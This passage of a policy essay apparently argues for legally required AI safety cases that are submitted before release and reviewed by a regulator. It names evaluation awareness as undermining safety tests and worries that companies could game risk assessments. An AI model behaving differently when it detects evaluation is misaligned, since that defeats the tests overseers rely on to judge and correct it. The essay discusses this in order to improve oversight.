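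The hardest objection to answer is that the methods are immature. Nobody can yet defend a precise figure for the risk from a frontier model, and evaluation awareness undermines some of the main tests. If a law required a case to prove that the risk was below one in a million, companies would have to stop or pretend they had proved it. thezvi similarly worries that a company could game Amodei's risk assessments fairly easily if it wanted to. A detailed legal template might make gaming easier, because lawyers could fill in the headings while engineers went on as before.

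This is a good reason not to write a numerical limit or a fixed format into law today. It is a weaker reason to let companies keep their arguments secret, since reviewers can't improve methods they never see. A legislature could start by requiring developers to submit a case before release and answer written objections, while letting the regulator reject only the clearest failures, such as a case that leaves out a known jailbreak. Hassabis's plan similarly starts with voluntary review and makes the test compulsory once the method works. He doesn't say who would decide that it works, but it shouldn't be the companies that would face the test.
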